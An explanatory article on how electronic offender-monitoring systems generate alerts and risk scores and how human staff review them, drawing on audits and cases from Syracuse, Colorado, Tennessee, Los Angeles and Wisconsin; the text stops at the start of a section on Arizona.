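# Human oversight of automated alerts and risk scores in offender monitoring

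## How monitoring systems produce alerts and who decides on them

Electronic monitoring remotely checks a person's location, curfew compliance or alcohol use through a device they wear or carry. Courts order it for people awaiting trial and as part of a sentence, and prisons and parole boards make it a condition of release. Britain's interior ministry, the Home Office, also orders it for people on immigration bail. The British call the worn device, usually strapped to the ankle, a tag, while Americans more often call it an ankle monitor or bracelet.

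*GPS Monitoring Practices in Community Supervision* (Heaton, 2016), a study for the US Justice Department, traces the first devices to the 1960s. Their developers intended to give feedback to young offenders who volunteered, to help them reform, but few people took up the idea. The devices returned in the 1980s as a way to confine people to their homes, and all fifty states had them by 1990. Satellite tracking spread after 2000, when the US military allowed civilian receivers much greater accuracy. Numbers have kept rising. The National Audit Office's *Electronic monitoring* (2026) reports that the prison and probation service in England and Wales recorded 28,700 people as tagged in March 2026, about double the January 2021 figure, though a change of definition makes the two hard to compare. U.S. Courts' *Federal Location Monitoring* reports that the American federal courts had roughly 8,000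 people under location monitoring at any one time in late 2024, at a cost of about $4 a day each, compared with $136 for a day in prison after conviction.

These devices produce more data than anyone could read. Heaton reports that a probation officer in Oklahoma in 2013 had an average of 1,336 location points to review each day, and 45,350 in the most extreme case. Software therefore sorts the data first, and officials mostly work from its output. This is usually an alert, a message the software creates when an event such as a missed curfew, a lost signal or a possible tamper triggers a rule. Officials also use risk scores, which are numbers or categories calculated from a person's record and circumstances to estimate the chance of a future event such as reoffending. These scores help officials decide whether a person wears a tag at all.

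### Tags and identity checks

The simplest tag sends a constant radio frequency signal to a receiver in the wearer's home. If the receiver detects no signal during curfew hours, it alerts a control centre, according to Community Justice Scotland's *Introduction to electronic monitoring*. Officials can also put a receiver at an address the wearer must stay away from, where it sends an alert if it detects the tag. Both receivers record only whether the tag is in range, so they cannot show where the wearer goes after leaving home.

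A GPS tag calculates its position from small differences in the arrival times of satellite signals. Heaton puts the usual accuracy at about 15 metres. It can be worse when a signal bounces off a tall building or a hillside, because the signal arrives late and shifts the calculated position. Heaton also wrote that receivers need an unobstructed view of the sky. According to U.S. Courts' *How Location Monitoring Works*, last updated in December 2024, current trackers do not need one and can also use mobile phone masts and Wi-Fi. Both statements may be right for the equipment of their day.

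How soon anyone learns a wearer's location depends on whether the system is active or passive. An active system collects a location as often as once a minute and sends it over the mobile network in near real time. A passive system stores the day's locations and uploads them when the wearer comes home and puts the unit in its charger. In 2014, Oklahoma's officers had a passive system and received alerts in a written report the next day.

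Alcohol tags measure the alcohol in the wearer's sweat. According to the UK government's guide *Electronic tags*, the tag takes a reading every 30 minutes but sends its data only once a day, at a set time when the wearer must be within 10 metres of a base station at home. If the wearer drinks just after an upload, the monitoring centre may not find out for most of a day. Other programmes use a hand-held breath tester. The one in Massachusetts photographs the person blowing into it. Software compares the picture with one taken at enrolment, and a mismatch raises an alert even if the test finds no alcohol.

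That comparison addresses a weakness of any device a person carries, which is that somebody else can carry it. Phone apps work in a similar way. The U.S. federal courts use one that requires a facial comparison or fingerprint and a password, and then records the phone's location. They also use automated calls that check a person's voice over a landline. They class both as spot checks suited to lower-risk people, not as continuous monitoring. For some people on immigration bail, the Home Office uses hand-held devices with periodic biometric checks instead of a fitted GPS tag. An identity check links a person to a place only at the moment of the check. A strapped tag reports its own location all day, but only the strap sensor links that location to the wearer.

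### From a sensor reading to a decision

The Massachusetts State Auditor's *Office of the Commissioner of Probation* (2021) gives the fullest published account of this process, covering the two years to June 2020. Suppose a court there has ordered someone to be at home from eight in the evening. The person wears a one-piece GPS tag, which a beacon in the home detects by radio when it is in range. At eight the beacon does not detect the tag. The software compares this sensor reading with the schedule staff entered at enrolment, finds that the tag should be in range, and creates a curfew alert.

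Alerts can omit what the equipment actually detected. Under the Massachusetts protocol, a missing signal can be reported as a curfew violation, and other rules lose information in the same way. On the older two-piece equipment, a "Bracelet Gone" alert appears when the wearer has moved out of range of the hand-held unit, but also when the bracelet's battery has died. A strap alert can come from someone cutting the strap or from staff fitting a new tag. The protocol says an exclusion zone alert means the offender "has violated a Zone", although the software has only a calculated position inside the zone, which is subject to error. If the tag fails to make its hourly call, the system waits another 90 minutes before raising an alert, so the tag may have been silent for two and a half hours by then.

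The next step is triage, which sorts alerts into those to close, check or pass on. Massachusetts sorts partly by type. Tier 1 covers exclusion zones, cut straps and tampering; Tier 2 covers curfews, low tag batteries and lost connections; Tier 3 covers mostly technical problems, such as an unplugged beacon. The centre received 958,384 GPS alerts in the two years, about 1,300 a day, and 59% of them were Tier 3. An employee handling our curfew alert tries to reach the wearer by phone or by a signal to the device, then checks the itinerary and notes for a hospital visit or court date. If nothing explains the absence, the employee calls the probation officer during court hours and they discuss what to do.

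At night the alert goes to a supervisor, who can refer it to a Warrant Management Unit of six senior probation officials. The officials receive the wearer's charges and court record, any history of ignoring summonses, earlier alerts and everything the wearer has told the centre. If they cannot resolve the alert, they issue a warrant and the centre notifies the police. The police may arrest the wearer before the officer who knows the case is back at work.

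The auditors drew a random sample of 60 from the 392,971 alerts in Tiers 1 and 2, compared the case notes with the protocol, and found that staff had followed the required steps. They did not test how many of the 60 people had broken a condition.

Agencies differ in who triages alerts. In Orange County, California, GPS technicians receive, investigate, resolve and document every alert under protocols set by the department, according to the Orange County Probation Department's *Continuous Electronic Monitoring with GPS* (2025). When Heaton surveyed agencies in 2015, California's parole service left the first sorting to its equipment vendor, while Michigan ran a call centre with 58 state employees. The questions staff ask also depend on the alert. When a tag moves without a satellite signal, the Oklahoma Department of Corrections (2022) has the supervising officer contact the person to verify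 the location and consider factors such as indoor work. That kind of explanation comes from the wearer and is lost unless someone records it.

In England and Wales, the company Serco runs the monitoring centre and reports suspected breaches to the official responsible in a breach notification. This consists mainly of a "breach pack" of documents and evidence, which Serco must send within a deadline set by its contract. The official sees only the alerts that the centre passes on, not the ones it closes, and the information that arrives can be hard to use. Probation staff told the National Audit Office that the packs are often long and difficult to interpret. Police said that early breach information used to lack the detail they needed to re-arrest someone, though this has improved.

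Who receives the alert and what can happen next depend on why the person wears the tag. The National Audit Office lists the possible outcomes for each group. For someone released from prison, a probation officer can talk to them about compliance, adjust the conditions, give a formal warning or start a recall to prison. For someone serving a sentence in the community, the last resort is a return to court. The police deal with breaches of court bail, and the court may then renew bail on the same terms, change the terms or remand the person in custody. The Home Office handles immigration cases, where outcomes range from new bail conditions to detention. Any of these officials may also take no further action.

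The last handover, in which decisions are reported back to the monitoring centre, works worst. A review for the Ministry of Justice found a recorded outcome for only 20% to 27% of breach packs, and nearly half of those outcomes were "no further action". That phrase can mean that the alert was wrong, that the breach was real but trivial, or that nobody had time to deal with it. Without the reason, the monitoring centre cannot tell which of its alerts were worth sending.

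### Risk scores

Risk scores are used earlier in the process, to help decide who is monitored. Heaton describes how Colorado's parole board used the Colorado Actuarial Risk Assessment Score to place people in an intensive supervision programme with electronic monitoring. The programme took everyone rated very high risk, and some people rated high or medium risk whose current offence was violent or sexual or whom officials had identified as members of a group that threatened security. In the federal courts, a judge decides case by case, guided by the law and an assessment of risk. People with a monitoring condition during federal supervision are twice as likely to be high risk as those without one. Risk also affects how strict the monitoring is. Under federal guidance, phone apps and voice calls are for lower-risk cases, and GPS is preferred where officers need to know a person's whereabouts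 outside the home or have identified a risk to a third party.

A wrong score is harder to catch than a wrong alert. A phone call or home visit may establish within minutes whether the curfew alert above is correct. A score that gives someone a 60% chance of reoffending cannot be checked this way. Even if the person never reoffends, the score may have been sound, because four in ten people with that score would be expected not to reoffend. In a single case, a reviewer can find only errors in the information used to calculate the score, such as another person's conviction or an out-of-date address. Testing the formula itself requires the records of many people over years, which an officer reviewing one file does not have. An official can still override a score by departing from its recommendation, but has less information on which to base that decision.

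### How many alerts are real

A false alert is one that the system raises when the person has not broken a condition. A missed violation is a breach that raised no alert, or whose alert nobody acted on. The balance between them depends on arithmetic that most people find surprising at first, which the following example shows with invented numbers.

Of 1,000 tagged people, 10 break a condition on a given day and 990 comply. The system flags 95% of those who break a condition and 5% of those who comply. On average, that yields 9.5 true alerts and 49.5 false ones, so only about 16% of the 59 alerts are real. If each takes ten minutes to check, the day's alerts take nearly ten hours. The system also misses one breach every two days, on average.

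A system that is right about 95% of people in each group thus produces alerts that are wrong five times out of six. The reason is that there are 99 times as many people in the group that complies. In general, let *b* be the share of people who break a condition, *d* the share of those whom the system detects, and *f* the share of compliant people whom it flags by mistake. Then:

share of alerts that are real = (*b* × *d*) ÷ (*b* × *d* + (1 − *b*) × *f*)

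With the numbers above this is 0.0095 ÷ (0.0095 + 0.0495), or 0.16. Better detection hardly helps. Raise *d* to 100% and the share of real alerts moves only to 17%. Cut *f* from 5% to 1% and it rises to 49%, while the checking time falls to a little over three hours. The share also depends on who wears the tags. If 50 of the 1,000 broke a condition each day instead of 10, half of the alerts would be real with exactly the same equipment. This is where the risk score and the alert meet: a programme that extends tagging to people who rarely break their conditions should expect a larger proportion of false alerts, even if nothing about the tags has changed. (A score for reoffending is only a rough guide to who will miss a curfew, so one should not lean on this too heavily.)

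Real programmes are harder to assess than the example because one dead battery can raise several alerts, and measuring the three quantities requires someone to establish independently what each person did. Published figures can be mistaken for these quantities. The same Ministry of Justice review estimated that England and Wales had between 530,000 and 3 million alerts a year, attributed 3% to 10% of them to software errors, and found that 10% to 50% led to a breach pack. The last range is the share of alerts that staff passed on, which equals the share of real alerts only if staff judged every one correctly. The software-error range may also leave out some false alerts, since an alert can be false for other reasons, such as the wearer being in hospital.

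Staff reviewing such a list can make two kinds of mistake. Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated output without enough checking, or to miss a problem that the system did not flag. In the invented example, an employee who passes on all 59 alerts reports about 50 people who did nothing wrong, and does not look for the violation that raised no alert. Alert fatigue is declining attention to alerts after many have proved unimportant or false. An employee who closes all 59 unread is right 84% of the time, which probably feels like good judgement, but misses every real breach on the list. Depending on how staff respond, the same alerts can therefore lead to a compliant person being jailed or a dangerous one being left alone.

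Heaton gives an early example of the strain that alerts can cause. When Denver began active GPS tracking, its officers received every alert and then informed former victims, which often caused undue alarm among victims and burnout among officers. Florida's corrections department concluded in the early 2000s that an officer who could supervise 25 people without electronic monitoring should have no more than 17 on active GPS. A vendor's monitoring centre later took over much of the alert screening in Florida, which freed officers' time but added another handover.

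Human review here means that a person with the information, time and authority to reject an automated output examines it, though the law has its own definitions. Clicking to close or forward an alert may or may not meet this standard. An employee at the monitoring centre can see the tag data and phone the wearer, but often cannot change a curfew that no longer fits the wearer's job. A probation officer may be able to get the curfew changed and may know the wearer well, but may have only the breach pack to go on and a long queue of other cases. The Warrant Management Unit in Massachusetts comes closer to the standard because it has the court record, the alert history and the power to withhold a warrant, provided that the number of alerts it receives at night stays small enough for six people to read.

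## New York and Colorado, 2013: alarms that nobody acted on

On 14 March 2013, David Renz, who was awaiting trial in Syracuse, New York, and Evan Ebel, who was on parole in Denver, got free of their electronic tags. Renz killed a woman and raped a child that evening. Investigators believe that Ebel killed two men over the next five days. Both tags had raised tamper alerts, which can indicate interference but can also result from a hard knock or a fault. Both violations were missed because nobody acted on the alerts in time. The inquiries afterwards left an unusually detailed record of what staff did.

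### David Renz in Syracuse

Federal agents arrested Renz on 9 January 2013 and charged him with receiving and possessing child pornography. Prosecutors first asked the court to keep him in jail, but withdrew the request after a probation officer reported that conditions including a curfew with electronic monitoring would help to reduce the danger he posed. Electronic monitoring was therefore part of the reason he was free. The judge set a curfew from 9 p.m. to 7 a.m. and warned him that any deviation would probably put him back in jail.

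The fullest account of what followed is *Ben v. United States of America*, a ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of New York in the lawsuit that the victims' guardians brought against the government. The court let the central negligence claim go ahead, but this was not a trial verdict. The ruling's figures on alerts come from a report by the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts.

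National policy required probation officers to inspect the equipment at least once a month, review each person's monitoring report every day, receive tamper alerts immediately, investigate them at once and report violations to the court. The Syracuse office had departed from this policy more than two years before Renz's arrest. To reduce false alarms, its equipment vendor suggested that the office stop receiving direct notice of tamper alerts lasting less than five minutes, and the office agreed. They intended the change to be temporary and planned to review it when new equipment arrived a few months later. The equipment came, but they apparently never reviewed the change. The short alerts still appeared on the vendor's website, which officers never checked in Renz's case.

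From 15 January, his tag sent about 40 tamper alerts that each lasted less than five minutes, and the office did not know about any of them. The office did receive seven longer alerts between 14 February and 15 March, though some of these may have come after the attack on 14 March. According to the Associated Press (2014), the lawsuit lists 36 short alerts and 10 longer ones. Either way, the tag sent 46 or 47 alerts in about nine weeks.

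According to the court, officers did not inspect the tag after the longer alerts or tell the judge about them. The officer in charge of the case once told Renz to leave the device alone. Renz later testified that the officer had also looked at it briefly once and found nothing wrong.

The attack began at about 7.45 p.m. on 14 March, when Renz kidnapped Lori Bresnahan and a child from a shopping mall. The ruling describes him as breaking his curfew, although the judge had set it to start at 9 p.m. If the curfew still started then, the tamper alerts were the only warning the system could have given.

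A federal judge's report in April found that officers had missed the monthly checks, which would have included inspecting the device. The Administrative Office found that supervisors had broken several mandatory rules by waiving the short alerts and failing to oversee the case. Its director, Judge Thomas Hogan, wrote to a New York congressman in June that the courts had reorganised the monitoring unit, retrained staff and dismissed or demoted some of them. The Star Tribune's *Feds fire, demote probation officers monitoring NY man charged with killing woman* (2013) reports that Hogan called the five-minute practice unique in the nation. However, the Los Angeles Times' *GPS monitoring alerts overwhelm probation officers* (2014) reports that the April review found officers in 12 of the 94 federal districts routinely ignoring short alerts, and that court officials ordered them to stop. Both accounts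 could be right if officers in the other districts received the alerts and ignored them, while only Syracuse had arranged not to receive them.

### Evan Ebel in Colorado

Ebel left prison on 28 January 2013, four years early. A judge had intended his sentence for assaulting a guard to follow his existing one but had not said so in court, so the prison system ran the two concurrently. The Associated Press' *Colorado Suspect Slipped Ankle Monitoring Bracelet* reconstructs the next seven weeks from state records. Parole officials put his chance of committing another crime at two in three and placed him on their most intensive level of supervision, with a daily phone call and a weekly urine test. For six weeks he complied with everything, and once called to ask why he had not yet been tested that week.

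Ebel's tag raised a tamper alert at 1.54 p.m. on Thursday 14 March, and the vendor passed it on. That night officials left him a message telling him to come in two days later to have the tag repaired. On 15 March he missed his daily call for the first time. On 16 March he missed the repair appointment, but staff did not record this until the 17th. By then Nathan Leon, a pizza delivery driver, had been shot dead. Officers reached Ebel's father on the 18th, and he told them he feared his son had fled. They searched Ebel's flat on the afternoon of the 19th and concluded that he had gone. A few hours later Tom Clements, the head of Colorado's prison system, was shot dead when he answered his front door. The state issued a warrant the next morning. Ebel died on 21 March after a shootout with police in Texas, where he fired the gun that had killed Clements.

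The Gazette's *DOC changes parole policy in wake of Clements killing* gives a less favourable version, in which no officer tried to call Ebel until 16 March. In both versions, staff treated the alert as something to deal with at an appointment. Tim Hand, the director of parole, told KRDO, a Colorado broadcaster, that officers expected Ebel to get in touch because he had clean tests, a job, a home and regular treatment. The tag could not have shown them where he was because, according to Westword, a Denver weekly, it used radio frequency rather than GPS.

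In April the department began requiring officers to respond to every tamper alert within two hours. If they had not made contact with the parolee, they had to be at the address within the same two hours. The department expected this to require overtime. It also arranged for the National Institute of Corrections, a federal agency, to audit its parole operations.

The amount of work the new rule created depends on which count of tamper alerts is right. The Associated Press reported 817 a month from 1,500 tags. Department documents that The Durango Herald described later in April show about 600 in six months, or 100 a month, consistent with a spokeswoman's estimate of three a day. The documents also list 89,000 alerts of all kinds in those six months. On those figures, fewer than one alert in a hundred was a tamper alert, and the state could answer all of these quickly without attempting to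 do the same for the rest, which the department said it could not do.

### Agencies without procedures

The two cases prompted the Associated Press to ask agencies across the country how they handled alerts. *Some ankle bracelet alarms go unchecked* (Caruso and Riccardi, July 2013) reported replies from 21 agencies, which had logged 256,408 alerts for 26,343 people in April, or nearly ten per person. The load on staff varied widely. Texas had about four alerts a day for each parole officer, and Delaware had about 17 for each field officer.

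Some agencies had detailed protocols and others had none. In Kentucky and Ohio, state officers responded only during business hours. In one Florida court circuit, a private company had one person on call to watch 81 people and no system for telling the police or the courts about violations. After a shooting there, the company took six hours to report that the suspect had removed his tracker. Corrections officials in Orange County, Florida, received so many alerts that they turned off all immediate notifications except those for tracker removal. One defendant then broke his curfew 53 times in a month without a response, and prosecutors accused him of killing a witness during one of those absences. The circuit's chief judge suspended nearly all electronic monitoring of defendants while officials redesigned the programmes.

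An agency's own settings can add thousands of alerts, as they did in Los Angeles County. The county put GPS tags on its highest-risk people leaving prison, about 300 of them by early 2014. It also set about 4,800 prohibited zones, including every school and park, and applied them all to everyone it tagged. A union official calculated that a ride on one metro line would set off ten alerts. The zones alone produced 7,500 messages a month. Until November 2013, the system sent every alert to every officer who supervised anyone on GPS, so some officers found more than 1,000 new messages in a day. The county ended the group messages, but the total stayed above 20,000 a month. In one overnight log, 65 people generated 135 alerts and no officer responded to any. Staff attributed one man's seven tamper alerts to a possible equipment fault.

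The Los Angeles Times' *One in four GPS devices on criminals in L.A. County were faulty* (2013) describes a county audit that found batteries that would not hold a charge and electronics that produced false alarms. The audit also found that some people had gone untracked for days without their officers knowing. The vendor, Sentinel Offender Services, blamed most of the faults on untrained officers who mistook flat batteries for broken equipment, and on wearers who did not follow directions. The department lost track of 80 tagged people in 2013.

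Probation chief Jerry Powers told the county's supervisors in February 2014 that the vendor and his own department were at fault, not his officers. He called the department's training and policies "inadequate and/or nonexistent", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Probation officials concede failures in GPS tracking of felons* (2014). No rule required officers to follow up an alert, and some did not know they could look up a person's location. The department decided to discard zone alerts from people moving at driving speed, replace the general zones with individual ones and train a unit of 12 officers. Another union official doubted that fewer alerts would be enough, because officers rarely had time to investigate even a small number.

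### The Tennessee audit

The most precise evidence on what officers do with alerts comes from the Tennessee Comptroller of the Treasury's *Board of Probation and Parole* (2012). The state's auditors examined all 38,476 alarms generated by 68 people on GPS between March and December 2011. They found that probation and parole officers had not cleared or confirmed 82% of the alarms, which they described as appearing "unmonitored".

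Later accounts are less cautious than this wording. Brookings' *Decades later, electronic monitoring of offenders is still prone to failure* reported that officers had not checked 80% of alerts. The auditors had established only that officers had not marked them in the software. An officer who read the email about an alarm and telephoned the wearer but never clicked the button would count as a failure. The auditors acknowledged that, without the click, the board could not know whether anyone had looked at the alert.

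The average also conceals large differences between types of alarm.

| What triggered the alarm | Alarms | Cleared or confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| The wearer was charging the tag | 27,129 | 16% |
| The wearer entered a general zone, such as a school or park | 5,232 | 19% |
| The tag had no GPS position | 1,879 | 37% |
| The wearer left a place where they had to stay | 830 | 16% |
| The tag failed to call in on time | 635 | 27% |
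| The wearer entered another prohibited area | 221 | 6% |
| Possible tampering with the strap | 31 | 84% |

Seven in ten alarms signaled that a person was charging the tag, as the rules required. When the auditors excluded these and counted only the six types of alarm that officers had to record, the share without any action was still 81%. Among those that lasted more than five minutes, it was 78%.

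Officers had little guidance. The board had no clear protocol for the new software until August 2011, and that protocol was still not final in July 2012. In 2011, budget cuts closed a centre that had screened alarms around the clock. The average officer in the tracking unit supervised 40 people, though the recommended number was 25. At the rate in the auditors' sample, 40 people would produce about 75 alarms a day. Officers asked for a "Confirm All" button, but the board refused on the vendor's advice because it thought the button would encourage officers to skim.

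The problem has persisted with newer equipment. *The Department of Criminal Justice's and Board of Pardons and Paroles' Processes* (Texas State Auditor's Office, 2023) found that the Texas department had not investigated all of its monitoring alerts either.

### The manufacturers' reply

Manufacturers told the Associated Press that they had never intended the devices to be foolproof. A spokesman for BI, which made Ebel's tag and about half of all those in use in the United States, said that officers had at first expected the technology to leave them free to play golf, but that it gave them a great deal of data to examine. The head of another company, Satellite Tracking of People, said that monitoring was a very good tool but not a complete solution.

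The reply is fair as a description of the hardware, since the tags in both Syracuse and Denver raised alerts and the response failed. But vendors also influence the response. A vendor suggested the five-minute rule in Syracuse, and a vendor advised against the button in Tennessee. Matthew DeMichele, a co-author of the US Justice Department's guide to electronic monitoring, told the Los Angeles Times that GPS vendors were in some ways selling police, politicians and the public "a false bag of goods". A court that releases someone because they will be tagged, as happened with Renz, is also relying on somebody to answer the alerts, and the manufacturer does not supply that person.

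### Careless staff or reasonable procedures

One explanation for the missed alerts is that staff were careless. Denver television reporters took this view of the Ebel case in an award entry to IRE, an association of investigative journalists, writing that parole officers at all levels had ignored critical alerts. The other explanation is that officers had alert fatigue for good reason, because ignoring alerts was reasonable most of the time and procedures gave staff no good way to recognise the exceptions.

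The best evidence of carelessness comes from Syracuse. The office received many short alerts, but that does not excuse its failure to act on the seven long ones, which national rules required it to investigate. A 2010 audit had already found that officers there were missing required visits. Hogan also thought the supervision of Renz was not typical of the federal system, though as head of that system he had an interest in saying so.

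The officer never received the 40 or so short alerts, because his superiors had agreed to the five-minute rule. The rule was probably a sensible guess for any single alert, but it was applied to each alert separately. If Colorado's higher figure is right, an ordinary tag there raised a tamper alert about once every two months, while Renz's raised 46 in roughly that time. The equipment may have differed, so the comparison is rough, but accidental knocks could not plausibly explain a gap that large. A faulty tag might, as staff assumed in Los Angeles, but a long series of alerts called for the inspection that the rules already required every month, whether the cause was a fault or tampering. A count of each person's alerts would have shown the need for an inspection, but nobody kept such a count. The five-minute rule also hid the alerts that could have shown the office that the rule was wrong.

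Neither explanation fits Colorado well. If the state had only three tamper alerts a day, staff were not overwhelmed by them, although those supervising high-risk parolees had 35 each against a standard of 20. According to the Associated Press, they also responded on the first night. Their mistake was to let six weeks of good behaviour outweigh the alert, and then to keep to the repair appointment after Ebel missed his daily call. The tamper alert alone might well have been a fault, but it was much harder to explain innocently when followed within a day by his first missed call in six weeks. The two-hour rule removes that judgement from the officer. Under it, someone would have gone to Ebel's door on the afternoon of 14 March, three days before the first killing, though he might not have been there.

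The Tennessee figures suggest that the problem was mostly procedural. Officers cleared 84% of tamper alarms and 16% of charging alarms, so they were not ignoring everything. Some of that difference arose because the software kept a tamper alarm open until an officer personally acknowledged it, but this also suggests that a well-designed procedure can get overloaded officers to respond. Their response to alarms for individual prohibited areas is harder to defend. They cleared only 14 of 221, a smaller share than for the schools and parks that people pass every day.

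The Renz and Ebel cases came to notice because people died, and the Tennessee auditors counted whether officers had cleared each alarm, not what had caused it, so this evidence can't show how often an ignored tamper alert is harmless. That would require agencies to record the cause of each alert. *Pretrial Supervision* (2023), a review by Congress's audit office, GAO, found that the federal courts still did not fully do so ten years after Syracuse. The local radio station WAER reported that the review followed pressure from a Syracuse campaigner and his congressman. GAO recommended that the courts track both the causes of important alerts and the time officers spend investigating them. In December 2025 a few pilot districts began using a new case management system in which officers must choose a cause for every tamper alert from a fixed list. The list separates proven tampering from things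 the wearer did without breaking a condition, such as damaging the tag by accident or needing medical care. The courts expect to have the system in every district in 2027.

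## Wisconsin: people jailed after their GPS devices lost contact

Wisconsin officials acted on alerts, unlike those in Syracuse and Denver, and police jailed people whose tags had lost contact, including at least one man who was where he was supposed to be. The fullest account is *State GPS Monitoring Has Huge Problems*, published in 2018 by the Wisconsin Center for Investigative Journalism, a non-profit newsroom. It draws on state and county records and interviews with 16 people who wore tags. The Center had first reported on the problem five years earlier.

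### The alerts of May 2017

Wisconsin's corrections department runs its own monitoring centre in Madison. When the Center reported, the monitoring centre had the equivalent of about 96 full-time staff, and the state was tracking roughly 1,500 people a day by GPS. The Center examined the records for May 2017.

| Record for May 2017 | Count |
|---|---|
| All GPS alerts | More than 260,000 |
| Alerts that officials sorted by hand | 81,000 |
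| Lost phone connections | 56,853, across 895 people |
| Lost satellite signals | 32,766, half of them serious enough to investigate |
| Staff requests for technical help with tags | 135, of which 93 concerned batteries or charging |
| Arrest warrants from the monitoring centre | 52 |

These figures come from the department's records. The Center did not explain how it got them, but it used the public records law to obtain department emails for a companion story carried by WPR, the state's public radio service.

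The 895 people lost the phone connection about 64 times each, or twice a day. The centre issued about one warrant for every 1,560 alerts that officials sorted by hand, so staff did not treat every alert as grounds for arrest.

The number of mistaken warrants among the 52 is harder to determine. In 13 cases, service requests indicate that the person's equipment was having technical problems around the same time. Coincidence probably explains only some of these. There were 135 requests that month, so at most about 9% of the people on GPS had one, and at that rate chance would account for about five of the 52 cases. But an arrest can itself prompt staff to inspect a tag and request a repair, and a person who damages a tag can cause both the warrant and the request. The 13 cases therefore deserve investigation but cannot be treated as a count of wrongful warrants.

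The Wisconsin Center for Investigative Journalism gave no total for jailings, probably because the department kept none. The department acknowledged in 2013 that it did not track how often alerts led to jail and had never audited the GPS system, which it had used since 2007, according to the Center's report that year (2013). In 2018 the Center reported that several people had been jailed one to three times since 2013 because of what they or the records described as malfunctions.

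### Cody McCormick

McCormick had a conviction in Minnesota for fourth-degree criminal sexual conduct, but the state did not make him wear a GPS tag. In late 2016 he transferred his supervision to Wisconsin, his home state, which required him to wear one for life. Staff fitted it in February 2017, when he was living in the basement of his grandmother's house in rural Monroe County.

Mobile reception at the house was poor, and the tag soon lost contact with the monitoring centre. Police found McCormick where he was supposed to be but still took him to jail. He spent about three days there and lost his job at his family's restaurant. According to records the Center cites, the poor reception caused the lost contact, but it is unclear whether staff knew this before the arrest or worked it out later.

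It is also unclear what staff concluded about McCormick, and they may not have needed to conclude much. Tristan Cook, a department spokesman, told the Center that when staff cannot resolve an alert, the department takes the person into custody to protect the public and to comply with state laws that require continuous tracking. It can hold someone for up to three working days while it investigates, and longer with an extension. Under this policy, a lost signal can be enough to jail someone. The police could see that McCormick was at home, but that did not restore the signal. It also could not show where he had been an hour earlier, which is the best argument for investigating further.

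In August 2017 McCormick moved to a flat in Sparta, four miles away, hoping for better reception. About four months later he went to jail again, for five days, because the system had allegedly placed him next to a library, one of his prohibited zones, for an hour. He said he had only driven past, and his roommate, who was in the car, agreed. The individual GPS readings might have shown whether he was right. At one reading a minute, a tag that stays in one place for an hour records about 60 points that vary slightly, while a tag in a passing car records only one or two near the library. An identical position repeated for an hour would suggest that the tag had stopped updating.

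In January 2018 police briefly jailed him on a warrant for tampering with his tag, a felony in Wisconsin. According to the police report, he showed them that he had not tampered with it. Officials brought no charge, and he later received a new tag. This was the easiest of the three accusations to disprove because police could inspect the tag, while a lost signal leaves nothing comparable to inspect.

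### What a missing signal can mean

A GPS tag needs both satellites and the mobile network, and the U.S. Courts warn that combining them compounds their weaknesses. If the satellite signal fails, the centre can tell that the tag is working but not where it is. If the phone connection fails, as it did at McCormick's grandmother's house, the tag may have calculated its position correctly but cannot send it.

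Both failures have many innocent causes. A witness at a 2013 legislative hearing listed rain, fog, dense vegetation, deep canyons, tall buildings and riding in a vehicle away from the window, according to the Wisconsin Center for Investigative Journalism. A person can also cause a gap deliberately by shielding the tag or letting its battery run down. WPR reported that some homeless people in Wisconsin had escaped monitoring by letting the battery die. But one man told the Center that his tag signaled a dead battery after he had fully charged it and driven for 50 minutes. The manufacturer, BI, advertised up to 80 hours on a charge. In February 2018, a group of state lawmakers introduced a bill to make deliberately failing to charge a tag a felony. Under the bill, a court would have to decide whether the person had chosen not to charge the tag or the battery had failed.

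The readings before and after a gap limit how far the wearer can have gone during it. Suppose a tag loses contact at home and reappears there *t* hours later. A wearer who can travel at *v* miles an hour can have gone no farther than *v* × *t* ÷ 2 miles from home, because he also had to return. In ten minutes, a driver averaging 60 miles an hour could have gone five miles away, and a walker a quarter of a mile. In two hours, the driver could have gone 60 miles away, so the calculation rules out few places nearby.

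To judge a longer gap, a reviewer needs the history of lost contact at that address. If the tag often loses contact there, including on evenings when an officer has confirmed that the wearer was at home, one more gap is weak evidence of a breach. If reception was good for six months and the gaps began last week, someone should find out what changed. Even a long history of harmless gaps doesn't rule out a breach, because anyone who knows that a house has poor reception can use it to hide an absence.

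Device diagnostics can further narrow down why contact was lost. A nearly empty battery just before contact ended suggests a different cause than a full battery and a strap alert. The best evidence may arrive late, since a tag that stores its positions while out of contact can upload them when it reconnects. Waiting for that upload may avoid a wrongful arrest, but it gives someone who has fled more time to get away.

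A phone call is quicker, but where the tag has no reception, the wearer's mobile may have none either. The monitoring centre can then call a landline or a relative. A home beacon with a landline connection could also confirm that the wearer was at home.

### The burden on the wearer

Police arrested Aaron Hicks in June 2012 because he had been out of range of his tracker for two hours. The tracker was a separate unit that he had to keep near him. The news site Wisconsin Watch (2013) reported that he said he had left it on the kitchen table while he watched a basketball game in the next room, as he had done before without causing an alert. He had little evidence beyond his own account. He refused to admit a violation and stayed in jail for 51 days, until he signed a statement agreeing that he had failed to comply with the rules. If the department filed that statement as a confirmed violation,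 anyone who later used its files to measure the system's accuracy would count the alert as correct.

James Morgan had a witness. In July 2012 his monitor repeatedly signalled that he was out of range while he stood in his own bedroom in Madison with a photographer from the Center, as Wisconsin Watch (2013) reported. He had at least eight spells in jail for alleged GPS violations between 2011 and March 2013, and three more arrests by 2018. Department records put one of the later arrests down to a lost signal that was not his fault. The episode in the bedroom does not show that the other alerts were false, but it does show that his equipment could produce a false one. (The people the Center interviewed also had an obvious reason to blame the equipment, so their accounts cannot show how common the problem was.)

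Some police officers checked the alerts themselves. Brian Schmidt, the sheriff of rural Price County, told the Center that he once refused to detain a man despite a warrant because the alert appeared to come from a malfunction. He said he was less likely to jail someone found in bed with a failing monitor. McCormick's situation in Monroe County sounds much the same, but the police there took him to jail.

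Evidence helps only if the official in charge is willing to consider it. In the Wisconsin Examiner's *Man’s Battle to Stay Out of Prison Raises Questions About Probation System* (2026), Dennis Simmons describes a case that did not involve GPS. A man had accused him of assault and of stealing a car. Simmons says that his family gave his probation agent a video and several statements that contradicted the accusation, and that she kept trying to send him back to prison. He spent months in detention. This is his side of the story, but it shows why someone wearing a GPS device might expect to lose even with good evidence.

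### How Arizona counted its alerts

By 2018 Wisconsin officials could not produce any evaluation of how reliable their system was. Arizona had figures from the first year of its programme, which began after a 2006 law required GPS monitoring for people on probation for dangerous crimes against children.

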